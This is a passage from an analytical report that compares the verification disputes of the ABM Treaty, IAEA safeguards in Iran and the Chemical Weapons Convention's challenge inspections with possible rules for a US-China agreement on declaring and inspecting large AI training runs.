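The treaty restricted where early-warning radars could be built because a radar deep inside the country could also help guide interceptors. Large radars take years to build, so having them already in place could give a government a head start on a nationwide defence. But one radar can both track satellites and detect missiles, so the Soviet Union could keep claiming that its radar was for tracking satellites as long as nobody could establish the radar's main purpose. It let a group of American congressmen visit the unfinished site in September 1987, but the dispute continued.

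Nitze had noticed in 1985 that the broad reading would weaken the American case against the Soviet radar. The exception for space tracking was unqualified, so a literal reader could accept the Soviet explanation. To call the radar a violation, the United States had to interpret the exception in light of the treaty's overall purpose, but that method ruled out its own broad reading of Agreed Statement D. The Soviet Union was just as selective, citing the treaty's purpose to oppose American lasers and its literal wording to defend the radar.

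By March 1987, Reagan had called the radar a violation in six reports to Congress, according to the Congressional Record's *Introduction of Bills and Joint Resolutions* (1987). He did not end the treaty in response. At the five-year review in 1988, his administration declared the Soviet Union in violation but did not declare a material breach, a stronger finding that could have justified suspending the treaty. In May of that year, the Senate voted 85 to 11 to set aside an amendment that would have postponed the INF Treaty until the president certified Soviet compliance with the ABM Treaty, according to Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 566* (1988).

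In October 1989, Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted to parliament that the radar violated the treaty, and the government agreed to dismantle it. As with nuclear testing, the breakthrough came more from Gorbachev's new policy than from better evidence. A rule based only on size, location and direction would have made the violation obvious in 1983. But it would also have restricted real space-tracking radars, which the negotiators had written the exception to protect.

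### What the Standing Consultative Commission settled

The treaty referred such disputes to a Standing Consultative Commission, in which American and Soviet officials met privately to discuss compliance and ambiguous situations. Neither side could outvote the other, and under Article XIII each decided what information to provide. The commission worked best when both governments wanted to resolve the dispute.

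The commission had some success clarifying the phrase "tested in an ABM mode". The treaty prohibited testing ordinary air-defence missiles and radars in this way, but didn't define the phrase. In April 1972, the American delegation listed examples, but only in a unilateral statement. One was firing an interceptor at a target that followed the path of a strategic missile. In 1978, the commission produced an agreed statement that clarified the phrase and the use of air-defence radars at test ranges.

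According to an American government introduction to the treaty, the commission had a very good record, and in every case the United States raised, the Soviet activity stopped or further information eased American concerns. That gives the commission too much credit for Krasnoyarsk, where work on the radar stopped only after years of public accusations and a change of Soviet policy. In 1977 the commission also discussed systems that combined old and new components, but the United States chose not to press for a decision, so the question was still open when the Delta 181 lawyers needed an answer ten years later.

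Sometimes a government didn't want the commission to resolve the legal question. For the 1988 review, the United States instructed its delegation to avoid an article-by-article discussion and the "precise legal meanings" of the provisions, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*. A detailed discussion could have drawn attention to the administration's broad reading of the treaty.

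After the Soviet Union broke up, the commission worked on the boundary between strategic defences, which the treaty limited, and defences against shorter-range missiles, which it didn't. In 1997, the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed agreed statements that separated the two partly by interceptor speed, as the Acronym Institute records. The statements never entered into force because the United States didn't complete ratification.

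### Why the treaty ended

On 13 December 2001, President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice that Article XV required, and the treaty ended in June 2002. He wanted to defend the United States against missiles from countries such as North Korea.

The broad reading couldn't have helped him. The system he later built used interceptor missiles, launchers and radars, the components listed in Article II, and was meant to protect the whole country. Article I prohibited such a defense regardless of the technology. Sofaer had acknowledged in 1987 that Article I governed the deployment of any system, and Shultz had told Reagan that deploying SDI in phases would mean departing from the treaty.

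The core commitment therefore outlasted the argument over Article V by almost a decade, and ended only when one party no longer wanted it. The dispute was about tests, at a time when neither government was ready to deploy the weapons. If the lasers had worked in 1987, the United States might have left much earlier. Bush also had less need for a strained interpretation because the exit clause let him leave legally.

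### Training methods that nobody has invented yet

An agreement on training runs would face new technology much sooner than the ABM Treaty did, because AI methods change within months. If it defined training as "training, currently consisting of pre-training and post-training", lawyers could repeat the argument over Article II almost word for word.

Suppose that two years after an agreement on AI training runs is signed, an American company finds that one model can write the weights of another directly. The method needs no training examples and only 10^21 FLOP, but the new model is as capable as one that used to need 10^25. China argues that this is training because it sets a model's parameters. The United States replies that the new model has learned nothing from data and that the computation is inference by the first model.

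If the treaty bans new methods until the parties approve them, as the MIRI draft does with its list of permitted techniques for runs large enough to require reporting, the company must wait. China could then withhold approval just to stop an American product, and the company might keep its next discovery secret. If the treaty allows new methods until the parties ban them, the company can release the model at once. The United States would have little reason to agree to a ban, and by the time it did, thousands of people might have copies. The default stays in force when the two governments can't agree, so drafters should state it explicitly rather than leave it to be inferred from a definition.

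American and Soviet officials discussed a possible compromise on lasers and other new devices. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records Nitze and the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov considering a numerical limit for each major component. The treaty's testing rules would apply only above that limit. In April 1987, Gorbachev also offered to have experts agree on a list of devices to keep out of space, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

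A training treaty could likewise permit experiments with a new method on small models, require the developer to report the results, and ban its use on larger models until both governments approve. The size limit could not be set in FLOP, because the company's method makes a capable model with very little computing. A limit of one billion parameters might work for a few years. The treaty should also have separate rules for studying, testing and releasing a model made with an unapproved method, because Agreed Statement D addressed only deployment and the two governments argued about testing.

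## Nuclear safeguards in Iran: when to declare and where inspectors may go

The United States and the Soviet Union checked compliance with the ABM Treaty mostly by satellite, whereas the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, sends inspectors into nuclear plants. Its long dispute with Iran is partly about when a government must tell it about a new plant and partly about which buildings its inspectors may enter.

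Iran renounced nuclear weapons and agreed to safeguards on all its nuclear material when it joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its Safeguards Agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, in force since 15 May 1974, sets out the main duties. A lower-ranking document, the Subsidiary Arrangements, gives the details in numbered codes. Code 3.1 sets the deadline for declaring a new facility.

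### How safeguards work

Iran must report how much nuclear material it has and account for changes in the amount. It must also supply design information, which describes each plant's layout, equipment and capacity. Inspectors compare these declarations with what they find, and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits.

The accounting works like a stock check:

unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

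The uranium enrichment plant at Natanz shows why inspectors also need the design. Between November 2008 and October 2009, Iran fed 10,412 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, into the plant. It took out 814 kg of enriched product and 9,080 kg of depleted and waste material, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009):

10,412 − 814 − 9,080 = 518 kg

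The Agency concluded that most of the remaining 518 kg was still in the plant's cold traps, which collect the gas by freezing it, and that this was consistent with the design. Inspectors who didn't know how the plant worked could not have told ordinary residue from theft. The Agency also made 31 unannounced inspections there between March 2007 and November 2009.

These checks cover declared material. To look for undeclared activity, the Agency relies mainly on the Additional Protocol, a separate agreement that requires broader declarations and opens more locations to inspection. Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for another building on a site they are already visiting. The host can use managed access to protect secrets, but the protocol doesn't exempt military sites.

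Iran signed the Additional Protocol in December 2003 and has never ratified it. It applied the protocol provisionally until February 2006, and again under the 2015 nuclear deal.

### Two deadlines for the same plant

The Safeguards Agreement requires Iran to provide design information on a new facility "as early as possible" before nuclear material enters it. Under the 1976 version of Code 3.1, the deadline was normally 180 days before the material was due. In 1992 the Agency's Board of Governors, which consists of member states, approved a stricter version. Under this modified Code 3.1, a government must send preliminary information as soon as it decides to build a facility or authorises construction, whichever comes first, and add details as the design develops. Iran accepted the change in a letter of 26 February 2003.

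The two deadlines can be years apart. Iran planned to start building a power reactor at Darkhovin in 2011 and commission it in 2015. If the fuel had been due on 1 January 2015, the older deadline would have fallen in July 2014. Under the modified code, the information was already overdue in March 2009, because Iranian officials had publicly announced the decision to build.

Early notice gives inspectors time to plan their cameras and seals, and to check that nobody builds in a hidden route for removing material. The modified rule also makes secret construction itself a breach, whereas under the older rule a government caught building an enrichment plant can reply that its declaration isn't due yet. Peter Crail described this loophole in the Arms Control Association's *Report Confirms Iran Did Not Meet Safeguards Obligations at Qom*.

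### Iran returns to the older rule

On 29 March 2007, five days after the UN Security Council adopted another resolution on Iran's nuclear programme, Iran told the IAEA that it had "suspended" the modified code and would return to the 1976 version. It argued that it had accepted the change in 2003 but that its parliament had not ratified it, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007). In 2011 an Iranian official went further, calling the code "merely a suggestion", according to South Asian Voices' *Iran's Tryst with the Modified Code 3.1*.

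The Agency replied that Article 39 of the Safeguards Agreement doesn't allow one side to change agreed Subsidiary Arrangements, and that the agreement has no procedure for suspending them. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Acton vs Joyner* (2010), the scholar James Acton treated the arrangements as binding, essentially contracts between the Agency and the state, while another scholar, Dan Joyner, doubted that they had any legal force.

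The Agency had the better case. Iran had accepted the code in writing, without making acceptance conditional on parliament's approval, and had submitted information about a reactor under it. If either side could return to an earlier version at will, the newer deadline would bind only governments willing to meet it.

The IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009) concluded that Iran was acting inconsistently with the Subsidiary Arrangements, but found it difficult to say that Iran had breached the Safeguards Agreement itself. The Agreement's phrase "as early as possible" is broad, and the IAEA had accepted the 180-day rule as satisfying it for some 22 years.

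The lawyer was much firmer about the reactor. In April 2007 Iran refused inspectors access to the heavy-water reactor it was building at Arak, arguing that under the older rule a visit so early in construction was not justified. Code 3.1 governs when a state must send information, not when inspectors may check it. The Safeguards Agreement gives the Agency a continuing right to check designs it has already received, so the refusal was inconsistent with the main agreement. By November 2009, inspectors were back at the site.

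### The Fordow disclosure

On 21 September 2009, Iran wrote to the Agency that it "has decided to construct" another enrichment plant. Western governments publicly revealed the site, Fordow, near Qom, that month. When inspectors visited in late October, construction was at an advanced stage. The plant was designed for about 3,000 centrifuges, but Iran had not yet installed any. It planned to start operating the plant in 2011.

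Whether the letter was late depends on which code applied and when Iran decided to build.

| When Iran decided | Under the 1976 version | Under the modified version |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2007, as Iran claimed | On time (due about July 2010 if material was expected in January 2011) | About 21 to 27 months late |
| Before 29 March 2007, as the United States claimed | Not yet in dispute, since Iran still accepted the modified version | At least 30 months late |

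The second row removes Iran's legal argument, because if Iran made the decision while it still accepted the modified code, it broke a rule that it recognised at the time. Acton made this point for the Carnegie Endowment in 2009, and argued that Iran was in breach even if the later date is correct, because it could not change the code alone.

Some evidence suggested the earlier date. Satellite images showed construction at the site from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006, and several governments alleged that design work on the plant had begun in 2006. Iran answered that the site was one of several emergency centres prepared in case of military attack, and that its atomic energy organisation received it only in the second half of 2007. A tunnel for an emergency centre may look much like a tunnel for centrifuges in satellite images, so the Agency asked for the original drawings and for access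 to the project manager and designers.

The Agency found that even on Iran's account of the date, the delay was inconsistent with the Subsidiary Arrangements. It added that the late disclosure reduced confidence that Iran had no other hidden facilities. A government that describes a declaration as voluntary leaves itself free to omit later ones. Iran presented its letter as cooperation beyond its legal duty, and after the Board rebuked it in November, its envoy threatened to end such "voluntary cooperation", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*.

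In resolution 1929 of 2010, the Security Council required Iran to apply the modified code. That gave the duty a second legal basis, which didn't depend on Article 39 or on Iran's parliament.

### "Anywhere, anytime" and 24 days

Disputes about undeclared sites predate Fordow. According to New Paradigms Forum's *Iran, Nonproliferation, and the IAEA*, an account highly critical of Iran, Iranian officials argued in 2003 that the Agency had no authority to inspect a workshop called Kalaye Electric because no nuclear material had been there. This would have been a serious legal argument if the facts had been true, but Iran later admitted testing centrifuges there with uranium hexafluoride.

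In July 2015 Iran reached a nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States (Congressional Research Service, *Iran's Nuclear Program*, 2019). Iran agreed to limit its programme and to resume applying the modified code and the Additional Protocol. During the negotiations, the American energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, said he expected "anywhere, anytime" access. Another official, Ben Rhodes, used almost the same phrase but applied it to Iran's known nuclear facilities.

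For the main enrichment site at Natanz, that was close to the truth, because the deal allowed daily access. For an undeclared site, the deal set out a procedure. The Agency first had to explain its concern and ask Iran for clarification. If the answer didn't satisfy it, it could request access in writing, and a clock started:

14 days for Iran and the Agency to agree + 7 days for a joint commission to advise + 3 days for Iran to comply = 24 days

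The joint commission's eight members were Iran, the six other governments and the European Union. Five votes were enough, so the Western members could outvote Iran, Russia and China together. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, either the United States or China could block an inspection alone.

Critics saw the 24 days as a waiting period that Iran could use to clean up a site. Supporters correctly pointed out that the protocol's 24-hour rule still applied and that the longer procedure set a time limit on disputes. But a government that wanted to delay could still have used all 24 days, and could also have prolonged the first exchange of questions, which had no deadline.

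The deal didn't exempt military sites either, though inspectors could not request access in order to interfere with military activities. Before the deal was signed, Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had ruled out foreign inspections of such sites. Both governments could therefore make claims about the deal to their own public that its text didn't support.

A 24-day delay was probably tolerable for nuclear material because uranium leaves particles that are hard to remove completely, but a training run leaves no such residue. At the chip speed and utilisation assumed in the first section, a hidden cluster of 2,500 H100s could perform about 2 × 10^24 FLOP in 24 days, twice MIRI's limit, and its operator could then wipe the drives or move the chips. An AI agreement that copied the 24-day period would need a way to freeze the equipment and records at a suspected site while the parties argued.

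### Closed sites since 2021

The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the modified code in February 2021. According to the June report in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), every country with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement applies the modified code except Iran.

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several undeclared locations. That day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The Agency planned to inspect it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the United States joined on 22 June. In November 2026 the Agency still didn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned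 about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

The modified code would have required Iran to report the plant when it decided to build it. Under the older rule, which Iran prefers, a declaration on 12 June was on time only if no nuclear material was due at the plant before about 9 December 2025. The Agency has never seen the plant, so it can't tell whether Iran met even the older rule's deadline.

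Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law on 2 July 2025. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on practical steps for inspections, leaving their legal rights unchanged, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation*. Iran declared that agreement terminated on 20 November. Even so, Newsday reported that by February 2026 it had let inspectors into almost every undamaged facility at least once. That month Iran told the IAEA that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February.

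In June the Agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, predicted that inspectors would return under an interim memorandum between the United States and Iran (Pandey, 2026, *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*). They visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other facility, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

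The IAEA Board resolved on 10 June that Iran could not unilaterally amend or suspend its safeguards agreement. The IAEA also published the resolution as *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against and can veto any action there, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) notes.

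Iran's foreign ministry denied any non-compliance and blamed the alleged breaches on the American and Israeli attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* shows that the attacks can't explain the original finding, which predates them and concerns uranium traces at undeclared sites.

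Safety concerns explain the lack of access to the bombed sites better than they explain the lack of reporting on uranium. Inspectors can't safely enter a collapsed tunnel, and a government whose declared plants have been bombed has reason to fear that new declarations will supply targets. But Iran could report what it knows about its uranium without opening a tunnel. Its conditions have also changed. On 18 November 2026 Grossi said that the Cairo agreement had dealt with Iran's safety concerns, but that Iran now wanted a wider political settlement first, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي: لا نعرف أين مواد إيران النووية* (2026). Kazem Gharibabadi, an Iranian deputy foreign minister, had said that week that access would have to wait until the war ended permanently. He suspected that inspections of damaged sites were meant to measure how well American weapons had worked.

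Iran remains in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it is still formally committed to not building nuclear weapons, and it denies seeking them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can't confirm that Iran is keeping this commitment. Before the June 2025 attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further, and the IAEA doesn't know where that uranium is now.

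### Disputed reading or refusal?

A government may break a rule because it interprets the rule differently, or because it doesn't want to do what the rule plainly requires. To tell which, one can ask whether the text allows the government's interpretation and whether the government followed that interpretation itself.

| Episode | Judgement |
|---|---|
| Return to the 180-day rule, 2007 | Disputed reading, with the stronger case on the Agency's side |
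| No access to the Arak reactor, 2007 | Refusal, since Code 3.1 doesn't govern visits |
| Late notice of Fordow, 2009 | Disputed reading on Iran's dates, refusal on the American ones |
| Undeclared nuclear material and sites | Refusal |
| End of the Additional Protocol, 2021 | Withdrawal from a protocol Iran never ratified |
| End of the modified code, 2021 | The 2007 dispute again, with a weaker case for Iran |
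| Closed sites since June 2025 | Refusal, partly excused by the attacks |

Iran's case on the modified code was weaker in 2021 because it had by then agreed for a second time to apply the code. There has also been an argument about resolution 1929 since September 2025, when, in the view of the Western governments, the Security Council's earlier resolutions came back into force. In their statement in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), those governments accuse Iran of trying to undermine the resolutions' legitimacy.

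Better drafting could have prevented the 2007 argument. If the Safeguards Agreement itself had required Iran to give notice when it decided to build a facility, Iran would have had no older version of the rule to return to. But no wording would have made Iran explain the uranium traces. Other governments could only put pressure on Iran to do that, and Russia and China could limit the pressure.

### When to declare a training run

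The drafters of an AI agreement would face the same choice of deadline. A party could report when it decides to build a data centre, when it reserves the chips, or when it starts the run. Suppose a developer takes two years to build a data centre for 50,000 H100s and orders the chips nine months before they go into use. It then does the 90-day training run described in the first section, which reaches 10^26 FLOP on day 58. The construction and delivery times are assumptions, and real ones vary widely.

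| Event that must be reported | Warning before the run starts | Before it reaches 10^26 FLOP | Before it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to build | 730 days | 788 days | 820 days |
| Reservation of chips | 270 days | 328 days | 360 days |
| Start of the run | None | 58 days | 90 days |

A report at the start of a training run would give about 14 hours' warning before the run reached a limit as low as the 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft, which is one reason the draft requires a report and approval beforehand.

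Construction notice gives the longest warning but the least detail. Two years ahead, a developer may not know whether the building will train models or answer users' questions, so a rival would learn about capacity but little about intentions. The notice also helps only once, because a second run in the same building could start with no new construction. If a developer rented 50,000 existing chips two weeks before that run, the chip rule would provide only those two weeks of warning.

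Fordow suggests that a company could also build an ordinary cloud data centre, reassign it to training later, and argue that it had not decided to build a training site until then. The duty should therefore also apply when an existing site's purpose changes. "Decision" and "reservation" need definitions, since a company may approve a budget, sign a power contract and pay for an option on chips in three different months. A signed power contract and a firm chip order would be easier to check than a plan.

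The most useful feature of the modified code is that it requires declarations at several stages. A party to an AI agreement could declare the site when it signs the power contract, add the number of chips when it orders them, and give 30 days' notice of each large run. Inspectors' right to visit should not depend on which of these declarations is due. Otherwise, a government could repeat Iran's argument about Arak and keep inspectors out until the chips were already running.

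## The Chemical Weapons Convention: unused challenge inspections and a disputed exemption

The International Atomic Energy Agency often had to argue with Iran before it could enter a suspected site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand an inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and that member may not refuse. No member is known to have used this right since the Convention took effect in April 1997.

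The Convention has 193 members. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *CWC Text Excerpts* reproduces their core commitment "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons. The Convention defines a chemical weapon mainly by purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as one unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Chlorine is therefore legal for treating a city's drinking water but not for use in a bomb. This definition covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet, which avoids the argument over new technology that arose under the ABM Treaty, but it requires inspectors to judge what a chemical is for.

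### Declarations and routine inspections

A new member must declare any chemical weapons and weapons factories within 30 days, and every member declares its relevant chemical industry each year. *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bertha, 2021) describes three lists, called schedules, and a fourth group for ordinary chemical plants.

| Group | Ordinary use | What a member must declare |
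|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Little or none | Production above 100 grams a year |
| Schedule 2 | Limited industrial use | Production above a set quantity |
| Schedule 3 | Large-scale industrial use | Plants making more than 30 tonnes a year |
| Other organic chemicals | Ordinary industry | Plants making more than 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes if the chemicals contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |

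The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, has about 100 inspectors to check these declarations. On a routine visit, the host country brings them to the plant within 12 hours of their arrival, according to the American Chemical Society. After a briefing of up to three hours from plant staff, the inspectors look around, ask questions and examine records.

These visits can miss a banned chemical that isn't on a list. The Novichok nerve agent that poisoned Sergei and Yulia Skripal in Britain in 2018 was already illegal as a weapon under the convention's general definition, but members didn't have to declare Novichoks until an amended Schedule 1 took effect in June 2020. A compute threshold would leave a similar gap in an AI treaty, since developers wouldn't have to declare a dangerous model trained with less compute.

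### How a challenge inspection works

Suppose one member suspects that another is making nerve agent in an undeclared pesticide factory. The suspicious member can ask for an explanation, which is due within 10 days, but it doesn't have to wait for one before requesting an inspection. It sends the request to the OPCW's director-general and Executive Council at the same time. The request must describe the site, the suspected violation and the evidence. The member can give the exact location later, but early enough for the host to get 12 hours' notice. The director-general checks that the request is complete and prepares a team, which may not include nationals of either country.

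The deadlines for an undeclared site come from the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, which reproduces the Convention's verification annex.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The host learns of the request and the location | At least 12 hours before inspectors arrive in the country |
| The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after they arrive |
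| The host accepts the requested boundary or proposes another | 24 hours after they arrive |
| Inspectors reach the edge of the site | 36 hours after they arrive |
| Talks about the boundary end | 72 hours after inspectors reach the site |
| The host lets inspectors inside | 108 hours after they arrive |
| The inspection ends | After 84 hours, unless the host agrees to extend it |
| Inspectors submit a preliminary report | 72 hours after they return to their office |

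A host that uses every delay can therefore keep inspectors outside for 120 hours, or five days, after the minimum notice. While they wait at the boundary, inspectors can film vehicles, examine those that leave and take air and soil samples. At declared industrial plants, by contrast, they can go inside after a briefing of at most three hours.

Five days would be too long for an AI treaty, since 1,000 hidden H100s could exceed MIRI's post-training limit in little more than a day. The Convention also forbids inspectors from searching people leaving the site. This rule would be a bigger problem for an AI treaty because an engineer could carry out a model's weights on a pocket-sized drive, while a chemical reactor is too large to smuggle out that way.

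### Thirty-one votes to stop an inspection

The Executive Council has 41 members, which the other parties elect. It has 12 hours from receiving the request to stop the inspection, and may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention's scope. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, this takes three-quarters of all the Council's members, and neither the accuser nor the suspect may take part:

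0.75 × 41 = 30.75, so 31 votes

If both countries sit on the Council, 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if nine of them abstain or support it. It also goes ahead if the Council does nothing. The MIRI draft requires consensus before an inspection can begin, so inaction would prevent the inspection.

A powerful country can't easily protect an ally under the Convention's rule for stopping an inspection. In April 2021, 15 governments voted against suspending Syria's rights in the OPCW, according to CCTV+'s *Netherlands-Syria/Chemical Weapons* (2021). Even if all 15 had been on the Council and eligible to vote, they would have had less than half the votes needed to stop an inspection.

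Because states could use the rule to harass each other, the Convention has the Council consider after each inspection whether the accuser abused its right to request one. If so, the Council may make the accuser pay part of the cost.

### What the host may cover up

Managed access lets the host protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit laboratory tests to checking whether particular chemicals are present. It may also limit how many buildings or rooms inspectors enter, as long as the inspectors choose which ones. If a factory has 40 rooms and inspectors choose eight at random, they have a 20 percent chance of entering the only room with evidence. If five rooms contain evidence, the chance of entering at least one of them is about 69 percent.

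The host must then make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion in some other way. If it covers a tank, for example, it might lift part of the cover or let an inspector look from the doorway. It may not use national security as an excuse to hide a violation.

Several countries have held trial challenge inspections. Tucker (2002) reports in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that British officials concluded from trials at government sites that no building was too sensitive for some form of access. They also learned not to be too helpful, because it made inspectors suspect they were being steered. The trials in these countries had used teams of about ten people, but a large complex might need many more. In a fictional case that Tucker's workshop discussed, the OPCW needed to send 30 inspectors, but the two airlines flying to the country each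 had only ten seats per flight.

An AI agreement could adapt the Convention's random selection of rooms by letting inspectors choose racks of chips at random, but it would need different rules on computers. The Convention lets a host cover computers or log them off, which is workable in a chemical factory because the evidence is probably in the pipes and tanks. In a data centre, inspectors need to check the computers themselves, and a host that logged them off could comply with the Convention's wording while revealing almost nothing about a training run.

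### Why nobody has asked

Bertha found in 2021 that no member had ever requested a challenge inspection, and none appears to have been requested since. Yet by 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention, and Cuba had accused the United States of violations over its base at Guantánamo Bay.

The drafters hoped that the threat of inspection would deter violations. It may have done so, but nobody can know how many secret factories governments decided not to build because of it. Deterrence also doesn't explain why the United States publicly accused Iran of violating the convention but didn't request an inspection. Tucker reported that some officials worried that the threat would stop deterring violations if no country ever requested an inspection.

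Fear of retaliation fits the American case better. A government that requests an inspection invites one in return, and Cuba had already named a possible target. The accuser may also have to reveal the source of its evidence, such as an intercepted call or an informant in the factory. Tucker gives both reasons, and they are plausible, but they rest more on expert judgement than on records of what governments decided.

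Requesting a challenge inspection has probably become politically harder over time. As Bertha notes, the first one would attract enormous attention, and an inconclusive result could discredit the procedure. A government might also hesitate to confront a suspect's powerful ally. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, write that accusers have tended not to request inspections when the violator had such an ally, though they give no figures. Syria's case is consistent with this, since Russia defended it at the OPCW. Russia couldn't have blocked an inspection alone, so the obstacle would have been the political consequences of requesting one.

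The best-supported explanation for the lack of challenge inspections is that governments had other options. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other members sent Russia four questions about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, according to *OPCW* (Quinn, 2021), a summary of that year's conference. The answers didn't satisfy them, but they didn't request an inspection. An inspection might not have helped much, because the accuser has to name a site, and a poisoning doesn't necessarily reveal which laboratory the poison came from.

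In Syria, the OPCW created special missions instead of using challenge inspections. The missions were easier to start but could do less. According to the International Peace Institute (2017), the OPCW's fact-finding mission could establish whether chemical weapons had been used but not who had used them, whereas a challenge inspection can examine whether a member used them. Sources told The Century Foundation that, after an attack on the town of Khan Sheikhoun, the OPCW decided that a visit to Syria's Shayrat air base fell outside the mission's mandate. Members did not give the OPCW a team to identify perpetrators until 2018.

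After a chemical attack killed more than 40 people in Syria in April 2018, the United States, France and Britain fired more than 100 missiles at three suspected weapons sites. Greengarden, in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. Georgetown Law, summarising his argument, notes that later reports questioned the intelligence about those sites. An inspection might have settled those doubts, but Syria could have obstructed it, and it would not have destroyed the sites.

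### The same rule with only two parties

If the United States and China copied the Convention's voting rule into a two-party agreement, neither could vote on a Chinese request to inspect a building in Nevada, and there would be no other members to block it. Every request would go ahead, including one to inspect an American intelligence agency's computers during a crisis. If the agreement instead required unanimous approval, the United States could refuse every time. The Convention avoids both outcomes only because dozens of other governments can judge a request.

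The two countries could allow each other a fixed number of inspections a year that the host can't refuse. With a limit of three, a government would be less likely to waste one on harassment. But if China suspected 12 buildings equally and only one contained a hidden cluster, it would have a 25 percent chance of inspecting that building within a year, assuming the chips weren't moved. More inspections would improve its chances but also expose more unrelated secrets.

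They could also ask a panel from other countries to reject abusive requests, if they could agree on its members. That would be unusual for a two-party treaty. In the database that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied, such treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95 percent of the time.

No voting rule helps if neither government is willing to accuse the other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore propose inspections that start automatically when monitoring detects unusual computing. For example, an agreement might require a visit if a data centre's power use exceeded the declared level by 20 percent for three days. This would remove the need for an accusation, but only at sites with meters. Governments would still have to request inspections of hidden sites.

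### Police, tear gas and the Moscow theatre

The Convention's main disputed exemption is for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". It lets police use riot-control agents such as tear gas, which briefly irritate the eyes, skin or airways, although the Convention forbids armies to use the same agents as a method of warfare. Members disagreed about whether police could also use chemicals that act on the central nervous system, such as drugs that make people unconscious.

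In October 2002, Russian special forces released a chemical aerosol, a mist of fine particles or droplets, to end an armed siege at Moscow's Dubrovka Theatre. They freed hostages, but the chemicals killed 125 people, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW*. A US State Department statement, which LatestLY reported, put the number of dead hostages at 129.

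The word "including" supports a broad reading, because it implies that law enforcement covers more than riot control. A government could argue that ending a hostage crisis is police work, and that the exemption therefore allows a drug that knocks out the attackers. The narrower reading relies on the requirement that a chemical's type and quantity fit its purpose. A doctor can adjust an anaesthetic for each patient, but police who fill a theatre with it can't control how much each person breathes in, so someone near a vent may stop breathing before someone at the back falls asleep.

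The OPCW's scientific advisers found that these chemicals have a very low safety margin as aerosols, even those that are safe under medical supervision. The OPCW (2021) gave the opioid fentanyl as an example. The advisers also concluded that such chemicals don't meet the Convention's definition of a riot-control agent. The United States was also concerned that countries were using the exemption to hide work on weapons.

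### The decision of December 2021

On 1 December 2021, the members voted on a proposal to settle the question. The proposal, the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), treats the use of these aerosols as inconsistent with law enforcement but doesn't address other permitted purposes, such as medicine. The OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Sixth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021) records 85 votes in favour, 10 against and 33 abstentions.

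The decision needed two-thirds of the members "present and voting". Abstentions usually don't count as votes, so it passed with 85 of 95, or 89 percent. If they had counted, it would have received 85 of 128, or 66.4 percent, and fallen one vote short.

China, Iran, Russia and Syria objected to the decision in the OPCW's *Joint Statement on behalf of 4 Delegations* (2021). They argued that the Convention lets each country choose its methods of law enforcement within the limits on type and quantity. They said the decision changed members' obligations without the required formal amendment, so it exceeded the conference's powers and had no legal effect. Russia's envoy, Alexander Shulgin, complained to TASS that the decision didn't specify which of about 10,000 substances it covered.

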